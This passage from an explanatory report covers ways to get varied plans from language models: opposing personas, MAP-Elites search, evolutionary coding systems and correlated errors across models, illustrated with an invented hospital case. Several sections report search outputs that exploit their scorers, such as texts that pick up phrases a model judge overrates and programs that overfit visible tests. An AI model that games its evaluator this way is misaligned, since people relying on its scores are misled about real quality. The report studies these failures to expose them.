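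Across five models and three tests, the personas lowered accuracy in 11 of 15 comparisons and raised it in three. On a test of graduate-level science, all five models lost 1.3 to 4.0 percentage points. Any one of these differences could be due to chance, but most were declines. When the researchers read the reviews, they found that aggressive reviewers often criticised correct answers needlessly, which confused the meta-reviewer and led the author to change right answers to wrong ones. The scores don't separate the aggressive reviewers' effect from the other persona's, because the variant used both.

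A simple formula shows when over-correction outweighs the benefit:

accuracy after opposition = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

Here p is the share of first answers that are right, a is the chance that opposition overturns a right answer, and b is the chance that it corrects a wrong one. If 90% of first answers are right and opposition corrects half of the wrong ones, overturning one right answer in 18 cancels the gain. If only 40% are right and opposition still corrects half of the wrong ones, it can overturn up to three quarters of the right ones before it does net harm. Opposition is therefore more useful on hard questions, provided that the opponent can recognise the right answer when the author can't.

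Offering a set of options gives some protection against over-correction. MARS had to give one final answer, but the managers can keep the original triage plan alongside the revised one. A bad objection then gives them more to read but doesn't remove a sound plan.

### Does a model dissent better because it has nothing to lose?

People who play devil's advocate risk being disliked or isolated, and they may argue weakly for views they don't hold. Han and Martelaro cite both problems as reasons to assign the role to an AI. An AI has no working relationships or career to protect, so it should be able to object more freely.

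This argument works fairly well for drafting rival plans. Chanin and Simko doubted that companies could find people willing to contradict a plan completely, as dialectical inquiry requires, but a model will usually draft the opposite of an ordinary business plan on request. They also suggested that each side argue for the other's plan, which is awkward for people with a stake in the result but easy to arrange with two AI planners.

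This reasoning applies less well to changing minds. In Nemeth's first experiment, the sincere and assigned arguments were identical, so the devil's advocate's discomfort can't explain the weaker effect. Participants reacted differently because they knew the devil's advocate was playing a part. People also know this about a model labeled "devil's advocate". The juniors' experience suggests that even a colleague's sincere objection can lose force when it seems to come from a model.

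The medical agents had no careers to put at risk by disagreeing, but without a dissenter they still mostly settled on an answer without debate. Post-training may be one cause, since it can make a model too ready to agree. The agents also ran on the same model, so they may have had little to disagree about.

Using the same model for the planner and the opponent is a serious problem. If the model rarely identifies ward beds as a cause of delay, the planner will leave them out and the opponent may object to the nurse's rota and the cost of the screen instead. Telling the opponent to be more aggressive would produce more objections of the same kind.

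Using a different model for the opponent might help, though different models can also make correlated errors. MARS gives mixed evidence. With Mixtral 8x22b as the author, accuracy on the science test was 44.0% when Mixtral also filled the other roles, 46.4% when the older GPT-3.5 filled them, and 41.7% when GPT-3.5 wrote only the reviews.

With dialectical inquiry, people can get around the blind spot by writing the reversed assumptions themselves. But the opponent can't reverse an assumption that nobody has listed, so if a model drew up the list, someone who knows the wards should check it for gaps.

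A model probably comes closest to sincere dissent when it produces a different plan without being told to oppose the leading one. If one of the managers' dozen personas has already proposed earlier discharges, the managers could develop that draft as the rival. They can then truthfully present it, with its evidence, as another planner's proposal rather than as devil's advocacy.

### Signs of empty opposition

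An opponent can follow its instructions and still add nothing. The most common sign is an objection that would fit any plan, such as "staff may resist the change" or "costs could exceed the budget". The managers can test an objection by checking whether it applies equally well to the evening-clinic plan. If it does, they learn nothing about triage from it. A useful objection identifies a step in the plan and a fact that would make the step fail, such as the hour when the wards usually free their beds.

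Requiring a fixed number of objections encourages empty ones. The aggressive reviewers in MARS had to find two weaknesses even if there were none. The managers could instead ask for the most damaging objection and let the opponent report that it found none.

A rival plan adds no real diversity if it shortens waits in the same way as the original. An opponent might replace the senior nurse at the door with a doctor, or with a tablet on which patients enter their symptoms, and call this a complete rethink, but both versions are still triage plans. The managers can check for this by placing the original and the rival in the categories they chose earlier, or by asking whether the rival would still shorten waits if triage at the door were already perfect.

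Another warning sign is an opponent that drops its objection after one reply. Suppose it objects that full wards will block the plan, then withdraws the objection when the planner answers that it has "taken ward capacity into account". That answer contained no new fact, so the opponent had no reason to withdraw. The managers can test for this by sending the opponent a reply that adds no information and checking whether it keeps its objection. They can also test the planner by sending it an objection they know to be false, such as that the department has no senior nurses. If the planner rewrites the plan without questioning the claim, its other revisions may also be over-corrections.

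## Searching for plans that are both good and different

Dialectical inquiry gives managers one rival to the leading plan. Managers who want a good plan of every main kind need a method that tracks which kinds they have, such as quality-diversity search, which keeps the best plan found in each category.

The best-known version is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune described in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). In a search for a fast robot, MAP-Elites returns the fastest design it has found for each combination of height and weight, such as tall and heavy or tall and light, while an ordinary search returns only one design.

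### How MAP-Elites works

The user first chooses a performance measure, such as a robot's speed, and a few descriptors, such as its height and weight. Dividing each descriptor into bands produces a grid, in which every combination of bands is a cell. The search then follows these steps:

1. Generate some starting solutions, measure them, and store each in its cell. If two belong in the same cell, keep the better one.
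2. Pick a stored solution at random.
3. Make an altered copy of it.
4. Measure the copy's descriptors and performance.
5. Store the copy if its cell is empty or if it beats the current occupant. Otherwise discard it.
6. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

A solution competes only with others in its own cell, so a fast short robot can't replace a slower tall one. A solution in one cell can still lead to a better one in another, because an altered copy often lands in a different cell from its parent. Mouret and Clune cite a 2015 experiment in which one search over the whole grid found better solutions for each cell than separate searches did.

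Some cells may stay empty, either because no solution fits them or because the search failed to find one, and the grid alone isn't enough to tell which.

Researchers usually report two figures for a finished grid:

coverage = number of filled cells / total number of cells

QD-score = sum of the performance scores of all stored solutions

*GAE* (2026) points out that the QD-score (short for quality-diversity score) can't fall during a search, because the search replaces a stored solution only with a better one. This assumes that scores are never negative and that a solution's score doesn't change later. A rising QD-score is therefore no evidence that a search works well, so researchers have to compare it with the QD-score that another method reaches after the same number of attempts.

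### A grid for the hospital

In the invented hospital case, the managers choose cost and stage of the visit as descriptors. A plan's cost is low (up to £100,000 a year), medium (up to £500,000) or high. Its stage is the part of the visit the plan mainly shortens. Arrival covers everything up to the first assessment, treatment covers tests and care in the department, and departure covers the wait to get a ward bed or go home.

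One language model drafts two starting plans and then makes eight changes. Another scores each plan from 0 to 10 on how much it should cut waiting times.

| No. | Plan | Altered from | Cell | Score | Result | QD-score so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Senior nurse and fast lane at the door | – | Arrival, medium | 6 | Stored | 6 |
| 2 | Staff moved to the busiest hours | – | Treatment, low | 5 | Stored | 11 |
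| 3 | Patients enter symptoms on tablets | 1 | Arrival, low | 4 | Stored | 15 |
| 4 | Second scanner, open until midnight | 2 | Treatment, high | 6 | Stored | 21 |
| 5 | Senior nurse reviews ward patients at 8 a.m. | 1 | Departure, medium | 8 | Stored | 29 |
| 6 | Senior doctor at the door in busy hours | 1 | Arrival, medium | 7 | Replaces plan 1 | 30 |
| 7 | Wards prepare discharge papers the evening before | 5 | Departure, low | 7 | Stored | 37 |
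| 8 | "Streaming nurse", fast lane and new screen | 6 | Arrival, medium | 5 | Rejected | 37 |
| 9 | Nurses order routine tests while patients wait | 4 | Treatment, medium | 6 | Stored | 43 |
| 10 | New short-stay ward | 5 | Departure, high | 6 | Stored | 49 |

Plan 6 replaces plan 1 because both belong in the same cell and plan 6 scores one point higher. Plan 8 is the familiar triage plan under another name. It would have taken up a place in a plain list of ten drafts, but here it is discarded because it doesn't outscore plan 6. Plan 5, the best plan for departures, came from changing a triage plan so that the senior nurse's review takes place on the wards instead of at the front door.

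The finished grid looks like this:

| | Low cost | Medium cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Arrival** | Tablets (4) | Senior doctor (7) | Empty |
| **Treatment** | Busiest hours (5) | Early tests (6) | Second scanner (6) |
| **Departure** | Discharge papers (7) | Morning review (8) | Short-stay ward (6) |

Coverage is 89% (eight of nine cells), and the QD-score is 49 out of a possible 90. An expensive evening clinic that kept patients from coming in at all would belong in the empty cell, but none of the ten candidates fits that description.

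The QD-score should be reported with coverage. A grid with five perfect plans and four empty cells would score 50, slightly more than this one, but would contain three fewer kinds of plan.

### What language models changed

Before language models, a search program typically changed some of a design's numbers at random and then measured the result in a simulator. That works for a robot's leg lengths, but changing random words in a hospital plan would spoil it. A language model can make a sensible change, such as writing a cheaper version of the same plan. It can also read the new plan, assign it to a cell, and score it.

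In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023) used language models for all three jobs. In one test, GPT-4 wrote poems for a grid of five genres and five tones and rated each poem from 1 to 10. After 200 attempts, the search had a QD-score of 130, compared with 76 for 200 poems written without guidance and 99 for repeated rewrites of one starting poem.

The search still missed some cells, including some for limericks. The researchers then added a random genre and tone to each rewriting prompt. This did better, but it only matched a much simpler method, which asked for a new poem in a random genre and tone each time without using earlier poems. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from telling the model which cell to fill.

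Mouret and Clune anticipated this, noting that their method is unnecessary when a user can move directly from one cell to another. A robot designer can't do that, because nobody knows in advance which blueprint will produce a given weight and energy use. Hospital managers can come close, since they can ask for a cheap plan that speeds up departures. They could begin with nine such requests, one per cell, then use the search to improve the results and to catch plans that were supposed to be cheap but turn out to be expensive.

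Bradley and colleagues also tested short stories and opinion pieces, running each method for 2,000 attempts. The search clearly beat every alternative on the model's own scores, but human readers saw much less difference. Based on their ratings, the search had a rescaled QD-score of 0.772, against 0.767 for a fixed prompt with three varied examples, and they rated the fixed prompt's texts slightly higher on average (4.1 against 3.9). The readers were the researchers and some colleagues, who judged a small sample without knowing which method had produced each text.

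How the model alters a solution matters as much as the grid. In *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) had an open-weight model write programs, with 500 evaluations for each method. Basic MAP-Elites covered 18% of the cells, no more than ordinary sampling at 19%, while Bradley and colleagues' method covered 28%. Guo and colleagues reached 41% by also altering a short string of numbers fed to the model before the task, and by steering some changes towards neglected parts of the grid. The extra variety was useful for software testing, as programs from their grid helped reveal 4.2 unusual cases per function that a tester should check, compared with 3.1 for the earlier method.

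### Evolutionary coding systems

Computer programs suit this kind of search because another program can run and score them. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve established the approach. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores the result, and the system decides which program to change next. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) lists many successors, including OpenEvolve, GEPA, ShinkaEvolve and EvoX. These systems have improved mathematical constructions, scheduling rules and code for graphics chips.

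OpenEvolve uses a grid, though not all such systems do. It shows the model a stored program along with some of the best programs found so far, then stores the altered version only if that version earns a place in its cell. Many systems also run several parallel searches, called islands, which occasionally exchange their best programs. In *AgenticEvolve* (2026), each island has a grid with ten bands per descriptor and an agent that can run its own experiments before submitting a program.

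Mouret and Clune argued that a grid should also help find the single best solution, because it keeps the search from settling too early on one approach. The evidence from coding systems is discouraging. In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) compared 30 ways of running such a search on three mathematical problems with four models, using more than 3.1 million model outputs. Their baseline was a greedy search that always alters the best program found so far.

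The researchers estimated how often each method's best result would beat the baseline's on at least 7 of the 12 combinations of model and problem. The full OpenEvolve recipe, with a grid and islands, had a 3% chance, the lowest of any method. A greedy search that picked a random earlier program 20% of the time had a 91% chance, but even that advantage was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of methods tested. These results are a reason not to expect a better top plan from a grid. They are not evidence against using a grid to find a range of plans, because the comparison covered only the best score in each run, not the variety of the programs.

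Pelleriti and colleagues examined the edits that models made to programs in 121 runs of four systems. The most common type of edit adjusted numerical settings. Changes to a program's overall design were rarer but more likely to raise its score. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines the model added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier.

The researchers also took 15 programs from partway through runs and tuned only their numerical settings, with 24 evaluations each. In 13 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the whole run. Simple tuning could therefore have replaced much of the later search.

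A model asked to "improve" a hospital plan may change two nurses to three, then back to two. The managers can discourage this by naming a target cell in each request and listing the changes they have already rejected.

### Running the search with different models

A model proposes every change in a search, so a model that rarely proposes changes involving the wards will rarely fill the cells for departures. *DEI* (Donaghy and Rastogi, 2026) tested whether several different models would fill more of a grid than one model with the same number of calls.

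The task was Core War, a game in which two or more programs try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. The grid's two descriptors were a program's length multiplied by how long it survived, and the share of memory it touched. A program's performance depended on how well it survived against a pool of opponents.

A single model made 250 calls in each round. In a team of four, each member made 62 calls, for a total of 248. The mixed team consisted of GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, while each same-model team ran four copies of one of these. After every round, each member sent its best program to the others, where it became a new opponent and could also fill an empty cell in the receiver's grid. At the end, the researchers merged the four grids and kept the best program in each cell.

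| Search | Coverage | QD-score |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 63.0% | 20.46 |
| Four copies of one model | 59.0% | 29.85 |
| Four different models | 80.6% | 45.90 |

Splitting the work among different models widened the search, but splitting it among four copies of one model did not. The programs that team members exchanged help explain the difference. In the mixed team, 42% to 48% of the programs a model received belonged in cells that were empty in its own grid, compared with 9% to 35% in the same-model teams.

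The coverage result is more reliable than the quality result. The mixed team has by far the highest QD-score in the table, but in the caption to a graph of the same measure, Donaghy and Rastogi put the same-model teams ahead. Scores in this game also depend on the opponents, and each team built up its own pool of them. The study covers one game with only a few runs, so it gives some reason to use several models for the hospital grid but no estimate of how much they would add.

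### Keeping variety during training

The methods so far try to recover variety from a finished model. *EliteReplay* (Moussa, Lee and Kumar, 2026) instead used MAP-Elites to keep more variety during reinforcement learning.

They trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B-Base, to turn questions into database queries. Two queries can return the same correct answer in different ways, for example by combining two tables or by searching one table inside a search of another. Before training, they built a grid for each of 1,000 questions. The untrained model wrote eight queries for each question, then 64 more using prompts that gave it an approach to follow and usually an earlier correct query to vary. Only correct queries could enter the grid, and a shorter query replaced a longer one in the same cell.

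The number of filled cells rose from 1,132 after the first 8,000 queries to 2,708 after all 72,000, still an average of fewer than three per question.

During training, the model learned from rewards in the usual way, but it also practised reproducing 1,500 queries from the grids. The quantity that training minimised was:

0.95 × reinforcement learning loss + 0.05 × replay loss

The replay loss penalises the model for giving low probability to the stored queries. The table shows results on new questions, with 128 answers per question. To count different approaches, the researchers used the structure of the queries rather than the labels that had guided the search.

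| Training | Right on first attempt | Different correct approaches |
|---|---|---|
| EliteReplay | 52.5% | 9.1 |
| Replay of ordinary samples | 51.7% | 7.4 |
| Practice on the grid before reinforcement learning only | 56.9% | 3.0 |

Standard reinforcement learning also left 3.0 approaches, so the variety gained by practising the varied queries beforehand did not survive reinforcement learning. The best rival method left 6.2. Replaying ordinary correct answers throughout training accounts for about 70% of the gain from 3.0 to 9.1, and the grid search accounts for the rest.

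EliteReplay kept 62% of the correct approaches that the untrained model had used, while the other methods kept 34% to 39%. The benefit was clearest for ambiguous questions. For example, "employees of a department" can mean current employees or everyone who has ever worked there. EliteReplay's answers included both meanings for 27.0% of such questions, compared with 14.2% for the best competing method and 4.2% for standard reinforcement learning. The untrained model's answers included both for 37.0%, so EliteReplay still lost some variety.

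The loss in accuracy was small, as the other trained models got between 52% and 56% right on the first attempt. But the researchers could check every query by running it on a database. A developer training a planner this way would need an equally reliable way to check plans, and would have to repeat the test on larger models.

### Variety only along the chosen descriptors

A full grid can still contain plans that share a weakness. Bradley and colleagues saw this when they sorted stories by whether the hero was a spy or a politician. Many stories focused on the hero and neglected how the spy and the politician dealt with each other. Any writer would care about that, but no descriptor measured it.

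The hospital grid has the same problem. Plans 1, 5, 6, 9 and 10 all need more hours from senior staff or nurses. If the hospital can't recruit, five of the ten plans fail together, although they are in four different cells. The managers would see this only if "extra staff needed" were a descriptor.

The grid quickly becomes unmanageable as descriptors are added. With three bands each, two descriptors give 9 cells, three give 27 and five give 243. Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret, in a 2016 paper on scaling the method up, call this exponential growth the main drawback of MAP-Elites. Their version lets the user fix the number of regions the space is divided into, and places each solution in the region whose centre is nearest. But such a region is harder to explain to a hospital board than a cell labelled "low cost, departure".

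Bradley and colleagues suggest asking a language model which descriptors people would care about. Its answer may include one the managers have missed, but a model that leaves the wards out of its plans may also leave them out of its descriptors. The managers could also run the search twice, once with cost and stage as the descriptors and once with extra staff and cause of delay.

The model can also put a plan in the wrong cell. It might count a triage plan with a paragraph on discharges as a departure plan, so the departure cell would look filled when it held no real departure plan. In the story and opinion tests, people and the model agreed on the category of 83% of the texts, while two people agreed on 80%. The model was therefore about as reliable as a human reader, but both would make some mistakes when sorting hospital plans.

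### Plans that only look good

MAP-Elites works by keeping the highest-scoring plan each cell has received, which makes it vulnerable to a poor scorer because that plan may be the one the scorer overrated most. If a model gives extra points to plans that mention real-time dashboards, the search will gradually fill the grid with such plans, whatever their stage or cost.

Bradley and colleagues found signs of this. The model's quality scores ran from 0 to 1 and mostly agreed with human ratings, but the agreement weakened between 0.995 and 1, the range that texts reach after a long search. They suspect that some texts had picked up phrases that raised the model's scores but didn't appeal to people.

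Exact scoring doesn't remove the problem if the tests are too narrow. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the best programs for ten programming-contest problems on hidden tests that the search had not used. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems they attempted, meaning that their programs suited the visible tests better than the hidden ones. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve improved on the visible tests but lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden ones.

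A plan that gets a lucky score keeps its place until another plan beats that score. Guo and colleagues reduced this risk by taking the median of three evaluations and regularly rescoring 10% of the stored solutions. Bradley and colleagues suggest using several models as judges, which helps only if the models don't all overrate the same plans.

### Too few attempts

MAP-Elites comes from a field where each attempt takes little computation. According to *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume*, a 2018 paper on making the method more efficient, researchers typically use a few million evaluations to build a collection of robot behaviours. Searches with language models often involve a few hundred attempts or fewer.

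Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, had a model write programs that determine what a learning agent observes and what earns it a reward. They had to train an agent to score each candidate, so a run of only 30 candidates took one to seven hours of computing time. The candidates were sorted into a grid that kept the best program in each cell. They typically filled 15 to 20 cells, so each filled cell received at most two candidates on average. The researchers credit the grid with stopping the search from repeatedly refining one design, but most of the stored programs had faced little competition, so being the best in a cell is weak evidence of quality.

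*RadonBench* (2026) includes an even sparser case. GPT-5.6 Sol searched for arrangements of points with special geometric properties by making 20 alterations to a starting program, on grids of 120 and 220 cells. Even if every program had landed in a new cell, they would have filled at most 18% of the smaller grid and 10% of the larger.

The hospital's ten candidates are also mostly the first attempts in their cells, and only the cell for medium-cost arrival plans received more than one. With 90 attempts, each cell would receive ten on average. If the managers can't make that many, they should use fewer cells. Mouret and Clune describe a version that starts with large cells and divides them during the search. With it, the managers could begin with only the three stages and divide the cells by cost later.

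### Plans that nobody can score in advance

Testing a robot in a simulator or a program on a computer takes hours at most. The managers would need weeks to find out whether preparing discharge papers the evening before shortens waits, and they can't try ten plans on the same patients. The 7 in the grid is therefore a language model's rating of the plan's description.

When tests are slow, engineers sometimes use a surrogate, a statistical model that predicts a new design's performance from the designs already measured. *Data-Efficient Exploration, Optimization, and Modeling of Diverse Designs through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (2017) combines a surrogate with MAP-Elites. But a surrogate needs real measurements to learn from, and a hospital has usually tried only a few plans.

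A simulation of patient flow would be a better substitute in some cells. If the hospital has hourly records of arrivals, treatment times and free beds, an analyst can estimate what happens when 15 ward patients leave before noon instead of at 4 p.m. The simulation can't predict whether the wards will be able to discharge them by noon, and the plan's success may depend on that.

The managers could therefore treat the scores as rough and use them only to compare plans in the same cell, which have similar costs and act on the same stage. They could also keep the two best plans per cell and let someone who runs the wards choose between the two departure plans. A trial on one ward would then replace the model's estimate with a measurement, but only for the plan they tried.

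## Using models that differ in data, architecture or maker

A grid can keep the best plan of each kind only if some model proposes one. Managers who suspect that one model will always overlook the wards can ask several models instead, but this helps less the more often the models overlook the same things. Engineers studied the same problem in software decades before language models existed.

### Programs written separately from one specification

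In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately. A computer runs all the versions and uses the output that most of them give. The method depends on versions rarely failing on the same input. If two versions each fail once in 1,000 runs and their failures are independent, they will both fail on the same run about once in a million runs.

Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

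Six of the versions never failed, and the others succeeded on more than 99% of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests. Given their individual failure rates, independent failures would have produced only about 126 such tests. Eight versions failed together on two of the tests.

Programmers at different universities still made the same mistakes. In the first analysis, every shared fault involved versions from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give a wrong result in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, but forgot to check for 180 degrees.

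About half of the faults in Knight and Leveson's experiment involved more than one version. One explanation they offer is that testing removes individual slips but leaves the mistakes that many people make. Something similar could happen when managers review plans, because a wrong figure in one draft is easier to notice than an assumption that appears in every draft.

Supporters of N-version programming disputed the original experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing it. Forty years after the experiment, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated it with AI coding agents, which use a language model to write and test software. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the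 entry tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points when the task needed the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' agents.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 tests for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three. The worst program failed 10,469 tests, and the worst group of three failed 419. In each language, programs also failed together on exactly 419 tests, so one shared fault probably accounts for most of the failures that voting could not remove.

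### Two formulas for joint failure

Programmers don't have to copy one another to fail together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that it is enough for some inputs to be harder than others. Let θ be the share of all possible versions that fail on a given input. If two versions are picked at random, the chance that both fail on that input is θ². Averaged over all inputs, this gives:

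joint failure = average of θ² = (average θ)² + variance of θ

The variance measures how much difficulty differs from one input to another. It can't be negative, so joint failure is at least as common as it would be if failures were independent. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose two models each fail on 2% of easy tasks and 38% of hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common. Each model's average failure rate is 20%, so if their failures were independent across all tasks, both would fail on 4% of them. If their failures are independent only within each kind of task, both fail on (0.02² + 0.38²) / 2, or 7.2%. The extra 3.2 percentage points are the variance of the failure rate across tasks. A failure by one model makes it more likely that the task is hard, and therefore that the other model fails too.

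In 1989 Littlewood and Miller extended the model to versions developed in different ways, which may not find the same inputs hard:

joint failure = average of θ_A × θ_B = (average θ_A) × (average θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if A and B tend to find the same inputs hard, and negative if each does well where the other does badly. Suppose both models fail on 20% of tasks overall, but they find opposite halves of the tasks hard. On any task, one model has a 2% chance of failing and the other has a 38% chance, so they fail together on 0.02 × 0.38, or about 0.8%, of tasks. If B instead found the same tasks hard as A but failed half as often, they would still fail together on 3.6% of tasks.

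If the evaluator can recognise a plan that works, an option set is useless only when every plan in it fails, so joint failure is the right measure for it. A majority vote can fail even when one of the plans works. Suppose each of three models has a 60% chance of overlooking the wards in the invented hospital, and they err independently on this task. A majority will overlook the wards 65% of the time, but all three will do so only 22% of the time. The managers should therefore keep a plan that only one model proposes.

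### The formulas applied to model-written code

Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, applied both formulas to programs written by 14 language models. The models solved three short problems, one of which was to decide whether one number divides the factorial of another. For comparison, the researchers used programs that people had submitted to a coding site before language models were in common use. They measured the benefit of pairing two programs as:

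improvement = average failure rate of one program / average joint failure rate of a pair

On all three problems, random pairs of model-written programs and random pairs of human-written programs improved less than they would have if the programs failed independently. Pairing a human-written program with a model-written one usually did better. On the factorial problem, among programs that failed one test in 100,000 on average, these mixed pairs had an improvement of 407, compared with 212 for two human-written programs and 119 for two model-written ones.

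On another problem, some human–model pairs failed together even less often than they would have if their failures were independent, which requires a negative covariance between their failures. Human and model programs tended to fail different tests. About 43% of the human programs failed each of 3,725 tests out of 5,000, compared with only about 2.5% of the programs from commercial models.

Large improvements can be misleading, however. In one case, pairing human programs with programs from open-weight models gave an improvement of more than 2.9 million. Almeida and colleagues warn that nearly all of that reliability came from the human programs, and that the models failed often but happened to fail on different tests. The problems were also small, and on one of them the models failed most tests, possibly because they didn't format the output as required.

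The experiment also shows that raising the temperature is no substitute for using a different source. On two of the three problems, a higher temperature made two model-written programs less likely to fail together. It had no effect on human–model pairs, and it cut the number of valid programs for the factorial problem from 3,723 to 1,964. Randomness seems to spread a model's errors around without much changing which tests it tends to fail. Asking models for programs in different languages worked better, especially when C++ was paired with Java. The nearest equivalent for a hospital would be to require different kinds of plan, such as a new rota and a new discharge routine.

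Almeida and colleagues pooled their models, so they can't show how much changing the model contributes. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) varied the model, the programming language and the prompt separately, using 12 models and 224 problems. Changing the model reduced shared failures the most. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, even when the new prompt asked for an unconventional solution.

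Even so, 66% of program pairs failed the same tests significantly more often than chance would predict. The overlap was greater on extreme inputs, such as the largest size a problem allowed. When five programs voted, average reliability rose from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. Five programs by the same model achieved 24% of the corresponding gain. These same-model groups were still more reliable, at 0.94, probably because the stronger models supplied more of the programs that passed the study's entry tests.

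### How often models give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two public collections of multiple-choice results to measure how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. In the first collection, which covers 71 models and comes from HELM, a Stanford project that compares models, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if the models had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the second, which covers 349 models and comes from Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

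The researchers then estimated how much each shared feature adds to this agreement. On the Hugging Face data, two models of average accuracy with different makers and architectures would agree roughly 40% of the time when both are wrong. Having the same maker adds about 7 points, and having the same architecture adds about 8. Changing both therefore lowers agreement from 54% to roughly 40%, which is still three times the chance level.

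More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for maker and architecture. On the HELM data, sharing a maker raised agreement on wrong answers by only 2 points. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement rose by about 13 points, from 60% to 74%. Some of this increase may come from the questions, since those that accurate models still get wrong may be unusually misleading or have a mistake in the answer key.

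Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite in code, where the failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models. The two studies count different things. On a multiple-choice question, a tempting wrong option can lead every good model to the same answer, while a program can go wrong in many ways. Planning probably resembles both, because a plan can fail in many ways but published advice may make one mistake especially tempting. Neither study tested plans, so managers can't be sure that the best models from several companies will make different planning mistakes.

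Shared errors also affect how one model judges another. Kim and colleagues used some models' answers as the key for marking other models. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the judge's own company, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake. If the model that scores the hospital's plans also overlooks the wards, it may give full marks to a triage plan that ignores them.

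### How many independent forecasters three models are worth

Plans depend on forecasts, such as how many beds a hospital will free by discharging patients earlier. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to each give a probability for 568 yes-or-no questions from the prediction site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, so newer models may behave differently.

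A model's error on each question was its stated probability of a yes minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini, an average of 0.77. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training barely changed the average. All three models also tended to overestimate the chance of a yes.

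A standard formula converts such a correlation into an effective number of independent forecasters:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. If each model's error has variance σ², the variance of their average error is σ² × (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n. With independent errors it would be σ²/n, so the formula gives the number of independent models whose average would be equally reliable. The formula assumes that all the models are about equally accurate.

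The three forecasters count as about 1.2 independent ones, since 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) ≈ 1.2. Ten models with the same correlation would count as about 1.3, and adding more would never bring the total above 1.3. If the correlation were 0.2, within the range of 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for people, three forecasters would count as about 2.1.

Some of the 0.77 correlation comes from events being hard to predict rather than from shared misconceptions. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have a correlation of 1, since both would make the same error each time. The comparison with people is therefore fair only if the people faced equally unpredictable questions. But the formula still correctly describes how little averaging helps, because averaging can't remove an error that all the forecasters make, whatever its cause.

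The effective number measures accuracy, not variety. Three models with nearly the same forecasting errors could still propose a triage plan, a ward plan and an evening clinic. The managers would have three options, but if the models agreed that one of those options would work, the managers should count that as little more than a single opinion.

### Predicting which models will fail together

It is hard to tell from the outside which models will share blind spots. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, try to infer it from ordinary answers. They collected repeated answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts of the kinds used in the Artificial Hivemind study, then measured how well two models' answers compress together:

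distance = (C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

C is the size of a text after compression, and xy is the two texts joined. Compression programs save space by exploiting patterns, so two texts that share patterns take up less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. If two answers compress to 1,000 and 1,200 bytes alone and to 1,800 together, the distance is (1,800 − 1,000) / 1,200, or 0.67. Two identical texts have a distance close to 0.

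The answers' length and mix of characters also affect this distance. To remove their influence, the researchers shuffled the bytes of each answer, measured the distances again, and subtracted the distances predicted from the shuffled versions. The remainder depends on the order of the text. They call it inferred generative-process diversity, or process diversity, because they take it as a sign of how differently two models produce their answers.

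They then compared process diversity with the models' mistakes on ten sets of test questions. On all ten, pairs with higher process diversity shared fewer wrong answers, after allowing for accuracy and for how different their answers were in meaning. The average correlation was a modest −0.22. Difference in meaning did not predict fewer shared mistakes once process diversity was held constant. Two models can therefore write plans with different embeddings and still be likely to make the same mistake.

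The researchers also used the measure to choose groups of five models. Under majority vote, those groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other equally capable groups, and slightly more correct ones. The method is easy to try because it doesn't require questions with known answers, but it doesn't show why two models' processes differ.

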